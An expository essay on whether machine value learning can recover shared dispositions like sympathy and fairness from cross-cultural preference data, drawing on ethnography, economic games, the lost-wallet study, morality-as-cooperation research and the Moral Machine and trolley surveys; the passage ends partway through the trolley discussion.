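# Learning Shared Human Values from Cross-Cultural Preference Data

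## What it means to learn a shared disposition from varied preferences

Value learning is the attempt to infer what goals a machine should have from what people do or judge. It often uses preference data, which are records of which options people chose or rated higher. These records vary between societies because people in different places live by different moral rules. But some thinkers since the Scottish Enlightenment have held that sympathy and a sense of fairness underlie most of those rules. If they are right, a machine might be able to learn these shared dispositions from cross-cultural data, which come from several societies and are labeled so that researchers can compare them.

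### Dividing a kill

Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, a successful hunter does not control what happens to his kill, according to *Hadza meat sharing*. Nolin, comparing several small societies, notes that people other than the hunter distribute large prey, though hunters' families may still get more than other families. *Carcass ownership and meat distribution by big-game cooperative hunters* describes a very different arrangement in the Indonesian whaling community of Lamalera, where a whale consists of privately owned shares defined by a complex set of agreed norms.

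Now suppose both communities condemn anyone who hoards meat while others go hungry. Villagers in Sierra Leone have a similar attitude. *Participation of women and children in hunting activities in Sierra Leone* reports that custom there gives particular parts of the animal to the owners of nets and dogs, and that anyone who refuses to share a large enough catch gets a reputation for "greediness". Some villagers hide their meat and sell it elsewhere to avoid demands to share it.

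Somebody who recorded choices in the two communities would find disagreement about how to divide meat and agreement about the hoarder. Those choices could reflect several things. A *preference* is an individual's ranking of one option over another, as when a whaler would rather have his own share than an even split. A *norm* is what a particular community expects and enforces in a kind of situation, such as the whaler's right to his share. A *disposition* is a standing tendency to feel, judge and act in a certain way, such as concern for another's suffering, which people express differently in different situations. An *explicit rule* is a principle or instruction that someone gives to a system in words, such as "Never let a neighbour go hungry", so that the system need not infer it from examples.

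Choices can follow a norm and reveal little about the chooser's own disposition. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* describes an experiment in which Hadza players each had four straws of honey, which they could keep or put into a common pool. The researchers tripled the pool and split it equally among the players. With more than three players, each straw given returned less than one straw to the giver, so a player who cared only about their own honey would have given nothing. The researchers ran the test four times, and people who had moved camp in the meantime gave close to the average of their new camp. A researcher with data from only one camp could have concluded that such a person was generous or stingy by temperament.

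The condemnation of the hoarder also has more than one possible source. It could come from concern for the hungry or from the hungry people's own wish for meat. *Authority matters*, a modelling study, treats the pressure to share as easy to apply and driven by the hope of a portion. In its model, individuals come to want to share for its own sake because disapproval from elders and peers is unpleasant. Two societies that make the same judgement therefore may not share a disposition.

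### Wilson's claim

In *The Moral Sense* (1994), an essay that condenses his 1993 book of the same title, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argues that people everywhere have a natural moral sense, which neither convention nor self-interest fully explains. He defines this sense as a "directly felt impression of some standards" for judging voluntary action. These standards are general and imprecise, and Wilson denies that people know moral rules intuitively. Rules conflict and people dispute them. To settle these disputes, he argues, people fall back on sentiments whose worth seems obvious to them.

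In *Is There a Social Science of Morality?*, the philosopher Scott Soames describes the four dispositions the book names. Sympathy is sensitivity to, and concern for, the well-being of the people one deals with. Fairness has three parts: reciprocity (help in return for help), equity (rewards in proportion to contributions) and impartiality (a disinterested third party settles disputes by rules known in advance). Self-control is the ability to resist temptation for the sake of one's future or to keep a promise. Duty is the disposition to honour obligations "even without hope of reward or fear of punishment", a definition Anderson quotes from the book in *Listening to the Moral Sense*.

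Few universal rules follow from these dispositions. Soames lists the tendencies that Wilson finds nearly everywhere, many with local exceptions and excuses. They include organising society around kinship, marriage as an institution that makes someone responsible for children, taboos on incest, and prohibitions on unjustified killing. The same disposition can lead to different rules. In the case of equity, people may agree that rewards should match contributions and still disagree about what counts as a contribution. *Contact in context* records that among net hunters in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the dog's owner has a right to the neck, the net's owner receives the head and back, and the person who first finds the caught animal gets the chest. Another village could follow the same principle and divide the animal differently.

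Wilson argues that affection for infants is more than a local convention, even though a survey of 112 preindustrial societies classified infanticide as common in about a third of them. He thinks it is a mistake to infer sentiments from actions, so he looks at the circumstances. Anthropologists had recorded a cultural justification for infanticide in 112 instances, and all but 15 involved food shortage, deformity or uncertain paternity. Parents almost never kill a child after its first year. If affection were mere convention, he argues, some societies would kill healthy, well-fed two-year-olds, who are often more of a burden than newborns. The evidence is weaker than the argument needs, since Wilson concedes that nobody knows how often infanticide happens and that the historical record leaves the parents' feelings unclear. But the form of the argument also applies to machine learning. On this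 reasoning, a disposition shows in how behaviour changes with circumstances, and a count of the behaviour alone can mislead.

Critics have found Wilson's idea of a moral sense vague. *The Origins of Morality*, a review of his book in First Things, complains that he describes it as a belief about how to act, an innate capacity, a set of habits, a feeling and a disposition. The difference matters to engineers because, unlike a habit, a belief can be given to a system as a sentence.

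Wilson holds that custom determines who is worthy of sympathy and who counts as an equal. Soames notes that communities everywhere have had the ingredients of the moral sense, yet only a few have extended moral obligation to all human beings, and those did so late. A machine that learned exactly what communities have in common might therefore learn a sympathy that weakens sharply toward people outside one's own group. Finding that a disposition is widespread does not settle whether a machine ought to have it in that form.

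### In every person, or in every society?

"Shared" can mean that every individual has the disposition. Sympathy is not shared in this sense because psychopaths lack it, and Wilson's book contrasts them with ordinary people. "Shared" can also mean that the disposition appears in every society, even if some individuals lack it. Or it can mean that most people in most societies have it, which is easier to satisfy but requires specifying how many count as "most". For populations, Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, calls a trait an absolute universal if it appears in all of them, a near-universal if it appears in most, and a statistical universal if it appears above a threshold that the researcher sets beforehand. Wilson makes claims about both individuals and societies, attributing sympathy to almost all humans and expecting the sentiments in every culture.

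The choice affects what data a researcher needs. Data from one informant in each of a hundred societies might support a rough claim about societies, but would give almost no evidence of how many people within each society have the disposition.

Singh also separates a psychological predisposition from the behaviour it usually produces. The Northern Aché of Paraguay have no lullabies. They seem to have lost them, along with other complex cultural traits, after a series of population collapses, although the psychological mechanisms for producing and responding to lullabies seem universal. The severity of jealousy also varies considerably between societies, partly with how much fathers invest in children and how certain they are of paternity. So a missing or weaker behaviour does not refute a shared disposition. But if defenders of universals can always reply that a disposition is present but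 unexpressed, their claim is untestable unless they say in advance which conditions suppress it.

### Scores from comparisons, and aims from conduct

Machines that learn from people commonly do so by way of a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome and that the system then tries to make large. One method starts from comparisons. People see two answers from a language model and pick the better one, and a computer fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score r. The usual formula links scores to choices:

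P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person chooses A. The chance rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. To fit the scores, the computer adjusts them until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

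In an invented example, people from two cultures choose between splitting meat evenly, dividing it into owned shares, and hoarding it. These options score 3, 1 and 0 in community 1, and 1, 3 and 0 in community 2. The formula gives these choices for each community and for pools that mix the two.

| Comparison | Community 1 | Community 2 | Pool, equal numbers | Pool, nine from community 1 to one from community 2 |
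|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split over owned shares | 88% | 12% | 50% | 80% |
| Even split over hoarding | 95% | 73% | 84% | 93% |
| Owned shares over hoarding | 73% | 95% | 84% | 75% |

A single reward model fitted to the equal pool gives both ways of dividing meat the same score, about 1.7 points above hoarding. It captures the common aversion to hoarding but predicts indifference between the two divisions, although each community has a strong preference. In the lopsided pool, community 1's norm scores well ahead, and the scores don't distinguish a value that everybody holds from a norm that most respondents live under. The scores also don't show what is wrong with hoarding. They rank three arrangements for meat, and without a description of what these have in common with other cases, they give no guidance about water in a drought.

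*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. The analyst describes the actions available to the person and what each would have led to, and assumes that the person was pursuing something with reasonable competence. An algorithm then tries candidate reward functions, predicts how someone with each one would behave, and keeps those whose predictions best match what the person did.

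Wilson cites, for another purpose, a 1960s experiment in which experimenters hired men to conduct interviews at a fixed rate for each one. They led some of the men to believe that they were unqualified, and therefore overpaid, and told others that they were fully qualified. The "overpaid" men completed fewer interviews but did them better. A reward function based only on money predicts no difference, since both groups earned the same per interview. Adding a term for pay that matches one's worth improves the prediction, and Wilson reads the result as a concern for equity. But a wish to prove a doubtful employer wrong would also explain the careful work. IRL can distinguish between such explanations only with assumptions about what people believe and want, and people from different cultures may not share the beliefs that the analyst assumes.

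### Two aims and a test

A researcher with cross-cultural data may want to recover what the cultures have in common or to fit a system to one of them. Both aims can use the same records and formula, but a system could do well at one and badly at the other. A system fitted perfectly to Lamalera would assign every share of the whale correctly, but might contain nothing that applied elsewhere. If a system had instead recovered concern for the hungry and a sense of proportion, it would still lack the rule that the Congolese dog owner gets the neck. Fit to a single culture is straightforward to check by testing whether the system predicts the judgements of new people from that culture.

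The first aim calls for a *held-out culture test*. A researcher collects judgements on comparable situations in, say, ten societies, fits the model on nine, and checks its predictions on the tenth, repeating this with each society left out in turn. The predictions have to beat a crude baseline, such as the average answer across the nine or the answers of whichever society most resembles the missing one. In the food case, a successful model would predict that people in the tenth society condemn the hoarder. Its predictions about how they divide meat would be uncertain at first, but it should need only a few local examples to improve them. A model that confidently predicted an even split would be treating a norm as a disposition. Since a disposition is expressed differently in different situations, the test should include new situations as well as new people.

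The strength of the evidence depends on which society the researcher leaves out. In the Leakey Foundation's *An interview with Steven Heine looking for human universals*, Heine says that a similar psychological response in two very different cultures is good evidence for universality, or at least a good starting point. He recalls that when Paul Ekman found that people from Western cultures agreed about emotional expressions, critics objected that these people might have learned the expressions from watching each other. Fitting a model on Sweden and Norway and testing it on Denmark would invite the same objection. Singh adds that even the standard anthropological samples contain societies that are not fully independent, and recommends samples that vary on as many dimensions as possible, especially those relevant to the trait.

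Personality research has already had a failure that such a test should catch. Psychologists repeatedly found that personality in wealthy, industrialised populations varies mostly along five dimensions. Singh reports that among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, the traits cluster along two. A model fitted only on the industrialised populations would have passed many held-out tests on those populations before anyone tested it on the Tsimane.

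Passing the test does not identify the cause either. Domesticated dogs are widespread, and Singh attributes this to diffusion, meaning that people got them from other people. Wilson counts affection for animals among the signs of a general human disposition to form attachments. Both can be right, so correctly predicting dogs in the tenth society would not show how much of their presence is due to trade and how much to affection.

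## Field experiments and ethnography on sympathy and fairness

A held-out culture test is worth running only if societies have something in common that a model can learn. Field experiments and ethnography both provide evidence on whether they do. Experimenters have given people in many societies the same task, often with real money at stake, and recorded how they behaved. Ethnographers, the anthropologists who live in a community and describe it, have recorded what its members praise and condemn.

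### Dividing money with a stranger

Many of the experiments use the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. According to *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, a proposer in the ultimatum game may offer half out of fairness or fear of refusal, and the *dictator game* removes the second motive because the responder cannot refuse.

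Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, report that university students usually offer half in the ultimatum game and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, students most often give nothing, although the average gift is 20–30%. Virtually all the early players were students, so the results could have reflected student life as easily as human nature. Henrich then found that the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, offered only 26% on average in the ultimatum game. He and his colleagues later ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In all, 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, for at least a day's local wages.

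Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Machiguenga and the Quichua of Ecuador, to 58% in the whaling community of Lamalera. Proposers did not commonly make the smallest possible offer in any society. Responders varied even more, as these five societies illustrate.

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
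| Gnau | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half were 30% or lower. In about half of the societies, responders behaved roughly as selfish players would. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that people everywhere will pay to punish a stingy stranger.

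In the ultimatum game, the Gnau and the neighbouring Au of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. Henrich and colleagues suggest that local gift-giving customs explain this. Accepting a gift there creates a strong obligation to reciprocate, and people who have not yet done so are in a subordinate position. A learning system designed to treat every refusal as evidence that the offer was too low would therefore infer the wrong preferences for these players.

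High offers are also ambiguous. The researchers used the refusals to estimate, where they could, which offer would have earned a proposer the most money. The average offer was above this figure in every group with an estimate, and clearly above it in about half of them. But proposers didn't know how often people would refuse, and the researchers concede that pessimism and a dislike of unknown odds could explain the gap.

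The dictator game gives better evidence of a willingness to share, though the team ran it in only three societies. The Orma gave away 31% on average, the Hadza 20% and the Tsimane 32%, and few or no players gave nothing. Even though nobody could refuse, these gifts were 70%, 60% and 86% of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game. Players may still have given to look good, because they were anonymous to each other but not to the experimenter. Henrich and colleagues also call the dictator game a "weak situation", in which details of wording and setting can change behaviour a good deal.

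Two features of a society predicted its average offer in the ultimatum game: how far people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with others outside the immediate family, and a combined measure of market involvement, settlement size and political complexity. Together they accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies, and people in societies with more trade tended to offer more. The researchers ranked the societies on markets and cooperation by standing in a line and swapping places until each was satisfied with the order. They say they cannot tell which way the causation runs.

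Within societies, the link between trade and higher offers mostly disappears. People who worked for wages didn't generally offer more than their neighbours, and Tsimane villages close to the market town offered no more than remote ones. These results fit better with groups developing norms for dealing with strangers than with individuals becoming fairer by trading. Group norms can also differ within a single community. In one Ecuadorian community where the Achuar and Quichua intermarry, the experimenter paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%.

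### Children who get less and children who get more

If adults in different societies have learned different norms, studying children might show what came before that learning. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children sat facing each other while an experimenter set out food treats for both. One child, aged 4 to 15, could accept or reject the allocation. If that child rejected it, neither child got anything. Some allocations gave each child one treat. Others gave the deciding child one treat and the other child four, or the reverse.

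A child can dislike getting less than a peer, which researchers call disadvantageous inequity aversion, or dislike getting more, which they call advantageous inequity aversion. Economists often give each dislike its own weight:

value of an allocation = own treats − a × (other child's surplus) − b × (own surplus)

Rejecting an offer is worth zero. Accepting one treat against four is worth 1 − 3a, so a child rejects it if a is more than 1/3. Accepting four against one is worth 4 − 3b, so a child rejects it only if b is more than 4/3. The second rejection requires a much stronger dislike of inequality, because the child gives up four treats instead of one.

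Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less than a peer, by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in Mexico. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did children also come to reject getting more, and they did so several years later. A model with a single term for disliking inequality would therefore work well only in some societies. A model with two terms could treat the dislike of getting less as widely shared and let the dislike of getting more vary.

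The shared part may be a concern for status rather than fairness. Blake and colleagues suggest that children may be applying an early idea of fairness to their own case or protecting their status against a competitor. The Mexican children often knew their partners, and the researchers suggest that they may have objected so late because there is less competition in a close-knit community. Sympathy cannot explain either kind of rejection, since the other child always lost treats too.

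The Ugandan result complicates a simple contrast between Western and other children. The schools there had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who could have passed on their norms, but the data are not enough to confirm this. Adults may also have the second dislike even where children do not show it. Warneken, one of the researchers, suggests in *A focus on fairness* (2015) that in some cultures it may emerge when people start to engage in more economic exchange. The sample also left out foragers, herders and small-scale gardeners, whose adults differ most from Western adults in the economic games.

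### Wallets at the front desk

People who care about others should help them even when they don't know they are in an experiment. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant handed each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, said they had found it around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a grocery list, a key and business cards with an email address, and some also held local money worth $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

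Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15, and reporting rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because neither security cameras nor the presence of other people changed it much. Employees who wrote to the owner also left nearly all the cash in place, with more than 98% of it still there when the researchers collected a subset of the wallets.

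Altruism is one possible explanation, since an owner who has lost more money needs more help. But in the usual economic models of altruism, people care about themselves more than about strangers, so a larger sum should make them less honest. Cohn and colleagues therefore add another motive, the wish not to see oneself as a thief. To separate the two motives, they left the key out of some wallets that contained money. A key is valuable only to its owner, so it should affect concern for the owner without affecting the temptation to steal. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key.

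The evidence for self-image comes from a survey in which respondents said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. Adding a key made no reliable difference. Cohn concludes, in a University of Zurich press release, that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a short-term gain. This is plausible, but it relies on answers about an imagined wallet, a limitation noted in the paper.

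The test with the key gives the clearest evidence of altruism in these experiments, but it took place in only three countries, all in Europe or North America. The 40-country result is about the effect of money, which self-image may explain better than sympathy does. The people at the counters were also at work, and their employers may expect them to deal with lost property. The share of wallets reported ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, so any common disposition led to very different amounts of honest behaviour.

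People are poor at predicting this behaviour. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to guess the American reporting rates, and their average guesses fell from 73% with no money to 55% with the largest sum. A group of 279 academic economists did somewhat better but also didn't expect reporting rates to rise with the sum. A machine that learned about honesty from these beliefs would wrongly predict that more money makes people less honest.

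### Seven kinds of cooperation in ethnographic records

Experiments cover a few dozen societies at most, but ethnographers have described many more. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used these descriptions to test a theory called morality-as-cooperation. The theory treats moralities as collections of solutions to the problems that arise in games where all the players can gain. It predicts that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession.

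The researchers looked for these behaviours in ethnographic records of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropological descriptions. They hand-coded the *moral valence* of each behaviour, meaning whether a text presented it as good or bad. Where the behaviours had a moral valence, it was always positive. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared equally often across the regions of the world.

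*Universals of Morality (without God)* (Godfrey, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Whitehouse later described one apparent exception, a case of admired theft. Whitehouse explains that this kind of stealing was a courageous assertion of dominance, so it put bravery ahead of property. The theory allows for this, since it predicts that people will condemn one form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a larger one. But unless the theory specifies beforehand which form is larger, almost any counterexample can be explained as a conflict between two of the seven forms.

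In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) replaced hand-coding with a computer search of ethnographic texts from 256 societies. They built a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven values and had the computer look for those words. They checked the results against the earlier hand-coding and again found most of the values in most societies, with minor differences by region and by how people made their living. Counting words is faster than hand-coding and can cover far more text, but it cannot by itself distinguish a villager's opinion from an ethnographer's choice of words.

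The counts don't support the conclusion of an article published by ProSocial World (2018) that "everyone agrees" that cooperating is the right thing to do. Suppose ethnographers mention bravery in 40 of 60 societies, always favourably. People in the other 20 may admire bravery, disapprove of it or have no opinion. Even if the 40 were a random sample, the data would be compatible with disapproval in up to about 7% of societies at the 95% confidence level. Ethnographers also don't choose what to write about at random, and according to *Gods are watching and so what?*, databases coded from ethnographies have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples of cultures. A single favourable mention may also reflect only one informant's view.

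An older survey that Curry and colleagues cite has the same problem. It found evidence that people treat cheating as deviant in 5 of 10 foraging societies, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the other five tolerate cheating or whether nobody recorded how they treat it.

The theory also covers sympathy and fairness less fully than the list of seven suggests. Curry and colleagues treat care as a generic term for several kinds of helping, not as a separate moral domain, so their study doesn't test for sympathy directly. They treat fairness as a solution to bargaining in which each side's share is proportional to its power, so shares are equal only when the sides are equally powerful. Wilson's equity, which rewards contribution, could recommend a different division. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust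 and purity.

### Intentions and outsiders

Two societies can approve of the same behaviour and still judge a person who departs from it differently. Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared eight small-scale and two Western societies. People in all ten took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but the weight they gave to a wrongdoer's intentions varied substantially. In the earlier example, two communities might both condemn letting meat rot while others go hungry, but only one might excuse a man who forgot the meat was there. A machine trained on outcomes alone would not learn this difference, and one trained only on the judgements of a society that cares a lot about intentions would apply that society's standard to others.

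There is also evidence that people widely favour their own group. Curry and colleagues cite a standard sample of societies in which loyalty to the local community is moderate or stronger in 77 of the 83 cultures with data, and loyalty to the wider society in 60 of 84. They count favouring one's own group among the behaviours that people should consider good everywhere, so part of their evidence that cultures share cooperative values is evidence that people share a partiality towards their own group. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found a related tendency to judge wrongs more harshly when they happen nearby.

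*Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* reports a small bias in the ultimatum game, where players offered an average of £4.73 to members of their own group and £4.55 to outsiders. In the dictator game the difference was not statistically significant. Players who gave more to insiders also tended to give more to outsiders, which would make sense if one general willingness to share influenced both. A small difference in one sample is weak evidence about other societies, or about situations with more at stake than a few pounds.

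The wallet experiment doesn't show how far sympathy extends, because employees were deciding whether to help someone who seemed to be a fellow resident. Each owner had a common local name and a grocery list in the local language. Cohn and colleagues found that employees reported wallets more often in countries whose cultural values extend moral norms beyond the in-group, but this is only a correlation.

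### Differences within a society

In the data of Henrich and colleagues, group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variance in individual offers, even though societies' average offers ranged from a quarter to more than half. The rest came from differences within groups, so two people from the same society differed nearly as much as two people from different ones. Once the researchers had allowed for group membership, proposers' sex, age, schooling and relative wealth didn't help to predict their offers.

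Falk and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Their Global Preferences Survey measured altruism, trust, reciprocity, patience and willingness to take risks among about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Preferences varied substantially between countries and even more between individuals within a country. A system that learned only each country's average would therefore often be wrong about individuals.

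Someone who plays the ultimatum game once may offer 30% out of habit, a passing mood or a misunderstanding, and all three add to the measured variation within a society. Researchers would have to observe the same people several times to learn how much of that variation reflects stable dispositions.

### Changing one circumstance at a time

Wilson argued, about infanticide, that a disposition shows in how behaviour changes with circumstances. If so, the most informative studies change a circumstance that matters to one motive and not to others. The missing key tested for concern about the owner. Switching from the ultimatum game to the dictator game tests for fear of refusal, and reversing which child has more separates the two dislikes of inequality. None of these changes identifies a motive completely, because a person who returns a key might be sympathetic or might be following a rule about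 returning keys.

Researchers who code ethnographies have only what somebody chose to write down, so they cannot vary conditions as experimenters can. They can estimate how widely communities praise a behaviour but can say little about why any member behaves that way. According to a summary of the fifteen-society project reproduced by the P2P Foundation, ethnographic and historical methods give only circumstantial evidence about motives, and the experiments are a way to fill that gap.

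The experimenters also needed ethnography to interpret their results. The Orma called the public goods game, in which players contribute to a common fund, "the *harambee* game", after the collections their households make for a road or a school. They gave 58% of their stake on average. An outsider who didn't know about the custom might have taken this for generosity towards anybody.

The Aché and the Hadza both share meat widely, so a coder who recorded only whether a society shares food would put them in the same category. Successful Aché hunters often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, and they avoid boasting. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until nightfall to sneak meat into their shelters, and Henrich and colleagues attribute their sharing to fear of the social consequences of refusing. In the ultimatum game, the Aché offered 48% of the stake and rejected no offers, while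 the Hadza offered 33% and rejected about a quarter of offers.

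## Moral dilemmas and questionnaires answered around the world

An experimenter who wants to play the ultimatum game with the Hadza has to travel to Tanzania. Dilemmas and questionnaires are much cheaper, because anyone with an internet connection can answer them, and researchers have used them to collect moral judgements from millions of people. But people respond to imagined cases and can choose only from the answers the researcher provides.

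### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Visitors judged 13 accidents per session, including two for each of the six factors being tested: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In every accident, the computer also varied three other factors at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether each group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The remaining accident was entirely random. Even excluding the entirely random accidents, there were about 26 million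 possible scenarios, so people hardly ever saw the same one twice.

Since chance decided how the factors were combined, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one by subtraction:

effect = P(a group is spared if it has the attribute) − P(a group is spared if it has the opposite attribute)

Both probabilities are averages over all the other factors. The effect for age was 0.49. Exactly one group survived each accident involving a younger and an older group, so the two probabilities add up to 1, which means respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, so respondents chose that option roughly 53% of the time. Some comparisons needed more care. For example, a passenger cannot cross the road illegally, so the researchers compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without crossing signals.

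Respondents' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, with age having the smallest effect of the three. They also favoured people crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people and women, but less strongly. Their weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

The researchers also compared characters who appeared alone. Respondents spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult man or woman, and a cat 16 points less often. They spared a criminal less often than a dog.

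Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their sets of nine effects were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and fit people. Only the preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing lawfully were about equally strong in all three clusters.

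This method finds differences between countries and is not designed to find what they share. Before grouping the countries, the researchers standardised each effect, measuring every country by its distance from the average country. If people everywhere strongly preferred humans to pets, standardising would remove that common preference and leave only the variation around it. To find what is shared, a reader has to look at the original effects.

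The further a country was from the United States on a measure of cultural distance, the more its respondents' choices tended to differ from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. People in countries with more economic inequality also tended to favour high-status characters more, with a correlation of 0.41. These patterns suggest that the answers reflect real differences between societies, though some of those differences may be local prejudices.

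The respondents chose to take part, and most of those who filled in a survey about themselves were men in their twenties and thirties with some college education. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the American population by gender, age, income and education, the direction and order of nearly all the effects stayed the same. But people who seek out a game about life-and-death choices may differ from others in ways this adjustment doesn't cover.

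### Adding the option of equal treatment

Respondents to the Moral Machine could save the woman or the man, but they could not say that the car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether leaving out that option affected people's answers. They asked 2,352 people from the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched each population, how self-driving cars should be programmed. A random half had to choose, for instance, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

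In the forced-choice group, 87.7% saved women. In the group with the third option, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving many people or few.

Random guessing cannot explain both results. If everybody who wanted equality had tossed a coin when forced to choose, and the other 2% had all favoured women, women would have won 51% of the choices. They won nearly 88%, so many people who would rather have the car ignore gender must still lean toward women when they have to pick. The forced choice measures this leaning accurately, but it leaves out the option that nearly everybody would put first and so shows only how people rank their second and third choices.

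A reward model fitted to the forced choices would make the same mistake. Under the formula given earlier, an 88% preference corresponds to a gap of about two points, so the model would score saving women about two points above saving men. Surveying more people would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be just as misleading.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that the wording made the third option more attractive, because the first two options contain the word "kill" and the third does not. They say it would be equally accurate to write that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, their third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features.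 Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording therefore affects how many people choose equality, but it doesn't account for most of the support on gender, fitness or status.

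They also argue that people who wanted the car to ignore age could have based their choices on another factor, since every scenario varied at least two. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared. This is true, but an effect of zero would be hard to interpret, because it would also appear if respondents did not care about age, or if half of them favoured the young and half the old.

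Awad and colleagues' best evidence comes from sliders that 585,531 users adjusted after making their choices. Each slider ran from one preference to its opposite, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, and also for social status, although users' choices had favoured people of higher status. It was not the most common position for saving humans, more lives, the young or people who cross legally. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which could have pulled the answers toward those choices. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted only sliders that users had moved, but people who move a slider may still stop short of where they would have put it without that starting point.

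Both teams found that, when people can choose equal treatment, it is the most common answer for gender, fitness and status. Their results differ mainly on age. About 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study chose equality, but most slider users still favoured the young. The slider users were volunteers from around the world, while Bigman and Gray's participants came from two Western countries, so either the samples or the methods could explain the difference.

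The dispute affects what a car maker should do. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed a rule prohibiting any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age. This rule goes against public opinion as measured by the forced choices, but Bigman and Gray's results suggest that most people would support it. In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans to choose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, and one that also considered age, gender and status. Of these participants, 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features.

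### Trolley problems in 42 and 45 countries

The Moral Machine website also offered three versions of the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody takes an action that kills one person instead. In Switch, somebody can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, diverting it also kills one worker, but the trolley would still reach the five if that worker's body didn't stop it. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it.

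*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. This order was the same in every country. The gap between Switch and Loop was small and looked similar across countries with large samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was larger and varied more among these countries, which suggests that culture affects how people judge the push.

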